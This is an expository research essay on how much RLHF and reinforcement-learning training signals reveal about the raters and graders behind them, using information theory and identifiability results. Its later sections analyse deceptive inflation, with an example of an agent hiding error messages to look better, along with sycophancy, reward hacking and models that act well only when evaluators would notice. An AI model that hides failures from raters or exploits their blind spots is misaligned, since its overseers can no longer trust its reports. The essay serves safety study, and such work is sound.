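# How much training signals reveal about the humans who give them

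## Who gives the signals and what there is to learn about them

A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then trains it further with signals of approval. People compare its answers, users click thumbs up or thumbs down, programs check whether its code runs, and engineers keep whichever version does best on a test. These signals depend on the tastes, instructions and mistakes of the people behind them, so a trained model carries some trace of those people.

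How much do training signals reveal about the people who give them, who could read that information, and could limiting the signals keep it small? One safety concern is that a model with accurate information about what its evaluators overlook, and when they are checking, could behave well only where somebody would notice. This concern has led some researchers to argue for systems that do not model humans at all. The people who give the signals also have a privacy concern, since their paid judgments, often on sensitive subjects, may hold clues to their politics, background or identity.

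### The people behind the signals

An evaluator is anyone who gives feedback on a model or designs the procedure for giving it, and a rater is an evaluator who scores or compares individual outputs. The best-documented raters are among the earliest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and all had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room, so each label reflects OpenAI's staff as well as the contractor who gave it. A few raters can also supply much of the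 data. Of the 56 contractors who produced the data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, five produced about half of it.

Developers now disclose much less. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documents of six model families and found descriptions of the raters only for a few early projects, which used 30 to 40 people, mostly under 35 and highly educated. Outsiders learn about the raters of recent models largely from journalists. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who spent six months training xAI's chatbot Grok recalled more colleagues from the humanities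 than from tech. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal ifeng, follows a contractor who wrote model answers and grading criteria for Mercor. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client".

### One comparison on its way into a model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The dataset records that the rater preferred the longer answer.

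No developer can pay a person to judge every answer that a model writes during training. The usual solution is a reward model, which learns from the raters' comparisons to predict which output they would prefer. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links those numbers to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

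P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore determine only relative rewards.

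InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave six to 36 pairs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to keep costs down. When two contractors judged the same pair, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time, so any one label depends a good deal on who gave it and when.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more probable. The policy is trained to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started as. Without this penalty,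 the policy may drift into text that exploits flaws in the reward model. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels, so whatever the policy learned there about the raters' preferences came through the reward model's scores. Commercial developers repeat this cycle many times. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes continual updates to the preference data, the prompts and the reward models, so later raters judge answers already shaped by earlier raters' judgments.

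Direct preference optimisation removes the reward model. The best solution to the penalised target gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r shows that an answer's reward equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) therefore puts the policy's probabilities into the formula and trains directly on the raters' choices, much as in ordinary supervised learning, without a reward model that would lose some of their detail.

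### Programs, judges and tests

Much of the scoring no longer involves a rater. A grader is any automated process that scores outputs in training or testing, whether a reward model, a program, or a language model acting as a judge. Programs are suited to grading code because it either runs or does not. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, and 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work. A judge can then apply the criteria at scale, though it may pass on its own biases. People still wrote the program, the criteria and the judge's instructions, so even automatic scores reflect their decisions.

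With scores this cheap, developers can afford many attempts at each prompt. Group-relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares the attempts with one another. Each receives an advantage,

advantage = (own reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times, and two attempts pass and score 1 while six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same value, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so the score does not mark the step that went wrong. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026)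 notes, the model learns nothing from the group.

Test results affect a model even when it never trains on the test. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and try out many recipes, meaning combinations of data and settings, then use test results to choose among them. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) searched for the best settings for three models under two training methods, ran each winner five times, and from each of the 30 runs kept the checkpoint that scored highest on 128 withheld examples. The weights it kept depend on those examples, even though none of them produced a training update. According to documentation that Chalkidis quotes, Google made the same kind of choice on a larger scale when it picked the final recipe for its Gemma 2 models based on the effect on helpfulness and harm. The feedback channel is everything that passes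 from evaluators to the weights through rewards, labels and selection decisions like these.

### Who the raters are, what they miss, how they test

An observer might want to learn who the raters are, what they miss, or how the developer tests. A signal can reveal one of these without revealing the others.

Facts about the raters can concern one person, such as age or politics, or the leanings of a whole team. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of people in the fifth group with 69.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.4 per cent for people whose labels they had trained on. The small gap suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the team, though a little may have been specific to individuals. All the contractors came through the same vendors and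 screening, so what they had in common may not be shared by people in general.

The rater's job also affects whose opinions a label reveals. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Some raters extend the designers' judgment to new cases, some provide evidence about a fact or about community opinion, and some have the authority to decide because they represent the public. A contractor who does the first job well produces labels that mainly reveal the designers' opinions.

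Evaluators have blind spots, which are kinds of error or feature that they systematically fail to notice or wrongly favour. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered its users. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* attributes the fault partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs up and down, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Some blind spots reflect no real preference, as when people answer questions on which they hold no opinion or change their answer with the wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that removing the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A reward model trained on all the ratings may learn these habits along with people's values.

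Knowledge of how evaluators test covers the questions in a hidden test, the passing score, and the signs that distinguish a test from ordinary use. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects lists the checks that OpenAI uses on a candidate model: offline evaluations, spot checks by experts, safety evaluations, and trials on live users. A model that had this list would know something about how OpenAI tests, and if it also knew that flattery had got past these checks, it would know one of their blind spots.

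### How a model could come to know

That list is on the public web, so a later model could have learned it from pretraining text without any feedback. Research papers contain a lot of similar material. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, thank their contractors by name and mention telling them to reward epistemic humility. Any model whose pretraining text includes the paper could learn both facts from it.

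Prompts and the environment can also reveal something about the people who give the signals. Contractors wrote the prompts for the first versions of InstructGPT, and raters for Meta's Llama 2 wrote a prompt before choosing between two answers, so the raters' own words went into training, along with any signs of their dialect or interests. Demonstrations, the ideal answers that raters write for a model to imitate, also give the model a person's prose rather than a verdict. In a coding task, the environment, meaning the files and tools the model can use, may even contain the tests that will grade the model's work.

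Feedback is the remaining route, and the hardest to isolate. To show that a trained model learned about its raters from rewards, experimenters have to rule out the text and the prompts as sources. A developer can filter documents or keep test files out of reach, but neither measure affects what the model learns from scores.

### Fitting an error without a picture of the evaluator

InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, saying that there was no one answer and offering several even when one answer was fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, which led the contractors to reward hedging and the reward model to learn to do the same.

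InstructGPT could have learned to hedge without containing any information about contractors as such, because hedged answers scored higher and so became more common. A moth's wings are similarly fitted to the eyesight of the birds that hunt it, though the moth contains no description of a bird. A policy that represented its evaluators would also have an internal state that stands for them, which it could use in situations where training gave no examples. It might hedge for a rater instructed to reward humility and answer a user bluntly. Both policies would hedge on ordinary training prompts. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change who appears to be evaluating and see whether the behaviour changes, or look for the internal state directly. The flattering ChatGPT shows why fit matters even without representation, because users got the flattery whether or not the model represented anything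 about them.

### The model and the outsider

Somebody who examines a trained model from outside is in a different position from the model itself. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) concerns the traces that training texts leave in the open model OLMo 2. Its experimenters computed the probability that each of many versions of the model assigned to every token of an evaluation set, under identical conditions, with a control model among them for comparison. The model has no such view of itself. In the middle of a conversation it does not read its own weights, it has no control version to set beside them, and the rewards of its training ordinarily never appeared to it as text; they changed the numbers that now produce its output. (An AI agent with its own weight files and the tools to analyse them would be an outsider in this sense.)

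An outsider may be able to recover a fact about a rater from a model's weights even if that fact has no effect on what the model does. A model can also act on some regularity in its graders that no outsider has thought to test for. Privacy research on trained models usually assumes that the adversary is an outsider, so its results apply to the safety question only with a further argument about what the model itself can use.

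## How much information a reward, a comparison or a selection carries

Feedback can reveal a fact about the evaluators only if it contains that fact. Information theory can measure how much information a signal could contain. This amount is the same whether a model or an outsider reads the signal, because it doesn't depend on the reader's skill.

### Entropy, mutual information and data processing

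The entropy of an unknown quantity X measures, in bits, how uncertain it is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If a label came from one of eight equally likely raters, the rater's identity has an entropy of three bits, since three yes-or-no questions can single out one person in eight. Uneven odds lower the figure. Had WebGPT's 56 contractors all contributed equally, the identity of the person behind a random item would have had an entropy of 5.8 bits. Five of them produced about half the data, so the true figure was at most about 5.0. For a quantity with two possible values, one of which has probability p, the formula becomes

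h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which equals 1 when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about X when somebody observes Y. It comes out the same if X and Y trade places:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose a rater is equally likely to prefer long answers or short ones, and follows that preference in 75 per cent of choices between a long and a short answer. An observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the preference. After seeing one choice, the observer can be 75 per cent confident of it. That leaves h(0.75) = 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the choice carried 0.19 bits.

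Now suppose the observer sees only the output of a reward model that reproduces the rater's choice 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The output matches the leaning 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent of the time and carries 1 − h(0.7) = 0.12 bits. No computation on that output can recover the lost 0.07 bits. This follows from the data-processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

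*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the inequality to all of a designer's preferences. The designer encodes them in a message of k bits, such as a dataset of choices, and an AI agent builds its reward function from the message. No matter how the agent does this, its reward function holds at most k bits of information about the designer's preferences.

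The inequality fails if information about X also reaches Z by another route. For example, a model whose pretraining text described its raters may contain more information about them than their labels did. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) accounts for this in a theoretical model where human values shape internal judgments, which in turn shape labels. One quantity limits what the labels reveal in a given context, and a separate term measures what the context itself reveals about the values. The limits that follow likewise apply to what feedback adds to the information the model already had.

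### Rewards, rankings and checkpoints

The second form of mutual information shows that no signal can carry more information about anything than its own entropy, because H(Y | X) is never negative. A pass/fail reward therefore carries at most h(p) bits, where p is the pass rate. That is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50 per cent, 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. The reward also carries almost no information when the model nearly always passes.

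These figures are averages, and a rare success can carry much more. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, a pass carries up to 6.6 bits and a failure about 0.014. A single attempt that gets past a careless grader could therefore reveal a lot. But the model would need about 100 attempts to find one, and those 100 scores together carry at most about 8 bits on average.

The marks given to a group of attempts at the same problem often carry less than one bit per attempt. Suppose eight attempts at a maths problem end in three different answers, and the answer key has one correct answer. Either one of the three is correct or none is, so only four patterns of marks are possible, and the eight marks together carry at most two bits about the key. Group-relative training also discards some information, because the advantages are all zero whether the grader accepts every attempt or rejects every attempt.

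A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most log₂ 362,880 ≈ 18.5 bits, even though it yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Even if all of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 ranked prompts had come with nine answers each, the rankings would have carried at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. By the data-processing inequality, the rankings could not have conveyed more than this to the policy through the reward model, however many new answers the reward model scored.

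Much of the information in a label may be unrelated to the team's shared preference. If InstructGPT's contractors all reported a shared preference with the same accuracy and made errors independently, their 73 per cent rate of agreement would imply an accuracy of 84 per cent, and one comparison would carry about 0.36 bits about that preference, out of a maximum of one. Some of the rest could still be information about the person who made the choice.

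Selection works in the same way. A developer who keeps one of 32 checkpoints makes a choice with 32 possible outcomes, which carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits about the test that decided it. If the last checkpoint wins half the time and the others share the rest equally, the figure drops to 3.5 bits. The length of the test makes no difference to the limit. Pass/fail marks on 128 withheld examples could hold up to 128 bits, but the choice of one checkpoint passes on at most five of them. Further choices add to the total, so picking one of 16 training recipes could contribute another four bits. (Somebody who can submit answers again and again and read every score can collect far more, which is how attacks on hidden tests work.)

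### One bit per episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, includes an argument that common forms of reinforcement learning absorb only about one bit per episode. It concerns policy-gradient methods, the family to which group-relative policy optimisation belongs. In the simplest of these, the update from one episode is

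G = S × A

where S is a vector with one entry for every weight, giving the direction that would make the attempt more probable, and A is the advantage, a single number that depends on the reward. The model wrote its attempt without seeing the reward function R. Given the history of training so far, S therefore holds no information about R, and the data-processing inequality gives

I(G; R | history) ≤ I(A; R | S, history) ≤ H(A)

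If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log₂ B. For a pass/fail reward, this limit is one bit, however many weights the model has.

The article's experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. Low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, did as well as training all the weights, even in its smallest version with about three million parameters. Thinking Machines had predicted this result from the bit count. However, the experiment does not measure how many bits each attempt carried. The article cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate, three million parameters could hold about six million bits, so the smallest version would have had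 enough room even if every attempt had carried 18 bits.

Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, divides the same figure by the length of an episode. In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits at first and perhaps three once the model predicts text well. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a pass or a fail, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long software tasks, an episode could run to a million tokens. Ord adds that a pass or a fail provides at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time does it provide that much.

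The number of episodes matters more than their length for how much rewards can reveal about evaluators. An episode with a million tokens of reasoning takes more compute than a short one, but its reward can't carry any more information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes according to Thinking Machines, so at one bit per episode, its rewards could have carried up to 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. That is far less information than the pretraining data contains, but far more than it takes to specify most single facts about a grader.

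### Which objections change the limit

Richer rewards can carry more information. A score with 32 levels can carry five bits, and a separate pass or fail for each of 1,000 steps can carry 1,000. According to the Oxford Martin AIGI essay, a reward stored as a 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits, but a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful ones. Thinking Machines describes one bit per episode as a feature of policy-gradient methods with a single final reward. An algorithm that also trains the model to predict what it observes could learn more from the same episode.

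How much detailed scores reveal depends on whether we want to learn about the model that gives them or the people whose judgments shaped it. A reward model can give each answer a finely graded number, and millions of these numbers may reveal a great deal about the reward model, including its flaws. They cannot reveal more about the raters' choices than the comparisons used to train the model do. If a language model acts as the judge, its detailed scores can carry information about the judge in every episode, while the people who wrote its instructions contributed only once.

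The limit on how much information a reward carries does not depend on how many weights it changes. One reward can alter billions of weights, but the model's weights and its attempt determine the direction of the change. The reward determines only the sign and size. Similarly, if an office keeps two 1,000-page manuals and sends one of them according to a coin toss, the recipient gets 1,000 pages but only one bit of information about the coin.

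The limits still hold when each update influences the next attempt, because the derivation conditions on the training history, so the limits for successive episodes add up. The derivation assumes that the attempt has no access to the grader. If a coding agent opens a file that contains the tests, its later actions depend on the tests, and so does S. The extra information comes from the environment, and the total can exceed one bit per episode.

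Another objection is that a few bits can matter a lot. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas a reward directly concerns the task the developer chose. The Oxford Martin AIGI essay concedes that much of the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has very little value. The model has also learned most of what it needs in pretraining, before it receives any reward. A model that can already write in 1,024 styles needs ten bits to select one, and far more to learn a new style from scratch.

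This objection doesn't change the limit, but it means a few bits can reveal more. If pretraining text has described a dozen kinds of grader, feedback needs to convey only about 3.6 bits (log₂ 12) to identify the right one. A low bit count is therefore less reassuring for a pretrained model than for one without pretraining.

### Finding one feature among 1,000

Suppose that raters favour one of 1,000 features of an answer without saying so, such as a numbered list or a reference to an expert. When only one of two answers has that feature, they choose it 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise they choose at random. How many comparisons would it take to find the feature?

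If all 1,000 features are initially equally likely to be the favoured one, identifying it takes log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. A comparison is most informative when each feature appears in exactly one of the two answers, with half the features on each side. Even then, the raters' noise limits what each comparison reveals about the favoured feature to 1 − h(0.6) = 0.029 bits. Dividing 9.97 by 0.029 gives about 340 comparisons.

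Fano's inequality turns this division into a proper limit. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for an unknown V with M equally likely values and a guess V̂ that is wrong with probability P:

P ≥ 1 − (I(V; V̂) + 1) / log₂ M

After 100 comparisons, for example, the guess can hold at most 2.9 bits about the feature, so any method must be wrong at least 61 per cent of the time. A slightly sharper version is

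I(V; V̂) ≥ log₂ M − h(P) − P log₂(M − 1)

The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that may remain once the guess is in: whether it is right, and, if it is wrong, which of the other values is the true one. By data processing, I(V; V̂) can't exceed the information in the comparisons, which is at most 0.029 bits times their number. The sharper version then gives these minimums:

| Acceptable chance of a wrong guess | Fewest comparisons that could suffice |
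|---|---|
| 50% | 138 |
| 10% | 293 |
| 1% | 337 |
| approaching 0% | 344 |

These numbers are minimums and may not be enough, but a crude method comes fairly close to them. It assigns the features to the two sides at random in each comparison, counts how often each feature was on the winning side, and picks the one with the most wins. By a normal approximation, it picks the right feature about two times in three after 344 comparisons and about 97 per cent of the time after 700.

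The minimum number of comparisons depends only weakly on the number of candidate features. It doubles to about 690 with a million features instead of 1,000. It depends much more on the strength of the raters' habit. If the favoured feature wins 55 per cent of the time instead of 60, each comparison carries about 0.007 bits, and the minimum for 1,000 features rises to almost 1,400.

Real pairs of answers do not always differ in the favoured feature. If they differ in it in only one comparison out of 100, the minimum number of comparisons rises a hundredfold, to about 34,000. InstructGPT's rankings supplied at least roughly 200,000 pairs, so the limit would not rule out finding even a feature this rare.

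Choosing comparisons well can bring each one closer to the maximum information it can carry, but it cannot beat the limit. The problem resembles group testing, in which a laboratory looks for a few defective items with pooled tests that sometimes give the wrong result. Scarlett and Cevher show that the same lower bound holds when the laboratory chooses each test based on earlier results. Getting closer to the maximum is still useful to developers, who want more from every label they pay for. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that estimates how uncertain the reward model is and selects informative comparisons. They report that this, along with other changes, made learning from human feedback dramatically more data-efficient. Each label may then carry more information about what raters value, and their quirks could also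 come through faster.

A policy that uses numbered lists more often because they won more often may already hold the ten bits in its weights. Bit counts alone therefore can't show whether a model represents the raters' habit or merely fits it.

### Large preferences and small secrets

Information about a fixed habit accumulates because every comparison bears on the same unknown. Cao uses Fano's inequality to derive a minimum error that extra labels alone cannot remove, but in that model the learner must infer each target from feedback of limited capacity about that target. The minimum therefore does not apply to a habit that stays the same across thousands of comparisons. Cao also suggests that once feedback has conveyed all it can about human values, further training tends to fit regularities in the feedback process itself. Cao offers this as an explanation of flattery and reward hacking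 but does not test it experimentally.

Describing everything people want takes far more information than describing a quirk. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information a reward function must contain about its designer's preferences for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. The bound grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as the agent becomes less likely to be able to bring about any particular outcome. Suppose safety requires an average value of 0.5, an agent with an arbitrary goal would reach about 0.01 (its average plus half a standard deviation), and even a capable agent could bring about any given outcome with a probability of at most one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits.

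Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement for a realistic coding agent to be millions or billions of terabytes. Their estimate relies on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, and argue that the requirement could still be just as large. It might be much smaller, though, if values vary smoothly from one outcome to the next.

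Identifying the favourite feature among 1,000 takes ten bits. The maths run with 320,000 episodes could have carried 32,000 times as much, and choosing one checkpoint out of 32 twice can carry at most ten bits. A channel can therefore carry enough information to identify the favourite feature even if it carries far too little to convey what people value.

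## Why feedback alone does not separate what evaluators value from what they miss

A limit in bits describes how quickly an observer could learn a fact from feedback if the fact affects the feedback, but some facts about evaluators do not. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if each of its possible values would produce a different distribution of data, so that unlimited data would determine it. If two accounts of a rater give every possible label the same probability, the labels carry zero bits about which account is true, no matter how many are collected.

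A few hundred comparisons can identify which of 1,000 features raters favour, but they may not show whether the raters value that feature or have failed to notice something wrong with it.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose raters compare pairs of programs. One program in each pair is shorter because it omits a check on user input, which leaves it open to attack. The raters choose the shorter program 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead in the Bradley–Terry model. They may like short code and not mind the missing check, because the program is for private use. Or they may like short code and fail to notice the missing check, for which they would otherwise deduct three points.

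| Explanation | Value of brevity | Value of the missing check | Shorter program wins | Shorter program wins after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like the shorter program | +1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Raters overlook the fault in the shorter program | +1 | −3 | 73% | 12% |

The ordinary labels are the same in both rows, so no method that uses only those labels can distinguish them. In either case, a policy trained on those labels would learn to leave out the check. Warning the raters about the fault would separate the two explanations, but somebody has to find the fault first.

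### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The pair fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. For a rater, the behaviour is the choice of labels, and the planner includes whatever the rater fails to notice.

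Every possible reward function fits the behaviour π when paired with the right planner, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. More observation would not help, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

Three of the pairs that fit are degenerate:

- The planner produces π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. This person wants nothing.
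- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. This person never makes a mistake.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This person always does what they least want.

Ordinary reward modelling comes close to assuming that people never make mistakes. It allows for random noise but treats any consistent pattern in the labels as something the raters value.

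Preferring simpler planner-reward pairs does not rule out the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying a planner to its reward takes one short instruction and gives the policy π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. The three degenerate pairs each need only a few more instructions than π, so they are all close to the simplest possible.

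The true pair probably needs a much longer program. It has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the shift is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that π does not settle such details, since people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and even one person's view can change from one occasion to another. They offer this part as a conjecture. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-symbol program.

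Favouring simple explanations is no better a way to tell a reward function from its opposite. Flipping the sign of every reward and having the planner flip it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob has bet so confidently that he may have a stronger one. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think the odds favour her, or she may have the opposite aim of losing to flatter him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Someone who could inspect how Alice decided might be able to tell which aim she had.

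Whatever an agent does on a person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the agent's loss at least half the largest loss possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that the observer cannot learn from behaviour. People make such assumptions all the time. When a student misses a deadline, we suppose that she misjudged the work, not that she wanted to be late.

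### What comparisons leave open when raters see everything

Suppose raters see everything a model did and choose according to the true total reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited data would still leave open for an agent that moves from state to state and receives a reward at each step.

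Comparisons of complete attempts cannot detect a change called potential shaping, which replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ, which is slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Over a whole attempt, the added terms cancel except for the one for the starting state. For example, ignoring the discount, an agent might get two points for opening a file and lose them on closing it. If Φ is the same for all starting states, every attempt's total shifts by the same amount, so no comparison changes. This ambiguity is harmless because the best policy doesn't change either.

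Perfectly consistent raters would reveal less about how much better one attempt is than another than noisy raters do. Someone who always picks the better attempt makes the same choice whether the gap is a tenth of a point or ten points. Noisy raters pick the worse attempt more often when the gap is small, so the frequency of their errors indicates its size. That size matters when a model has to decide whether to risk a good result for a chance of an excellent one. But the learner can reliably infer it from the errors only if the noise has exactly the form the learner assumes.

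Comparisons also don't constrain the rewards for events that could not happen in training. If the model is later used where those events can happen, the learned reward for them depends on the learning algorithm's biases. Rewards inferred from demonstrations are even less robust to a change of environment. Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's possible consequences have different probabilities in the new environment, the data may not constrain the learned value of that action at all.

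### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters often do not see everything. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands and show its user a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this situation. The agent produces a sequence of states s with true value G(s), and the rater sees only an observation o. From o the rater forms a belief B(s | o), a probability for each sequence that could have produced it. The observation therefore looks as good as the average under that belief,

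V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

and the rater chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry rule, applied to V. Ordinary training treats these choices as judgments of G. With enough data it produces a policy that maximises how good its work looks.

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics software. It can install normally, skip the installation, or install with a setting that hides error messages. A successful installation looks the same with or without the setting. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the job or hid a failure. Suppose that success is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0, that installation works half the time, and that the rater sees a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure behind such a log. The rater then values the log at −0.6 points. Installing normally is worth 2.5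 points on average, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth 2 points on average, but the rater values it at 4.7, so training favours it. The rater would prefer normal installation only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure behind such a log was more than five in six.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, on average, it looks better than a reference policy and makes raters overestimate its work by more. The definition refers only to the raters' errors, so a policy can meet it without representing the raters internally.

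Overjustification is the opposite failure, in which raters underestimate a policy's work less than they underestimate the reference policy's, but the work itself is worse. In a second example, the default setting prints nothing when an installation succeeds, and a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped it. So the agent learns to print long logs that the rater would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much they worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

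They prove that a policy that is best by appearance but not by true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is best by true value but not by appearance. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It also covers direct preference optimisation, since removing the reward model does not change what the raters saw.

### When knowing the raters' beliefs helps

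A learner that knew B could credit each label to what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues show exactly what would remain unknown. Another value function G̃ fits all the choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the rater's belief for every observation, and some reward function on states must be able to produce it. If only G′ = 0 meets both conditions, the labels determine the true values up to a constant.

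This happens in the example with the long logs, but some ambiguity remains in the example with hidden errors. Raters who see a successful installation can't tell whether the agent had turned error messages off, so their labels reveal only an average of the values they place on the two cases. If they think both cases are equally likely, adding four points to the value of one and subtracting four from the other changes none of their labels. A learner that knew their beliefs perfectly could still put a high value on success with errors hidden, and so train an agent to hide errors.

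Lang and colleagues tested both methods on four versions of these tasks with a simulated rater. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

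People's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they have a known bias than when they judge well. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper on inferring rewards, gives the example of a person who could reach either of two prizes by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever prize they prefer, so their behaviour does not reveal the preference, but an over-optimistic person goes for the prize they like better.

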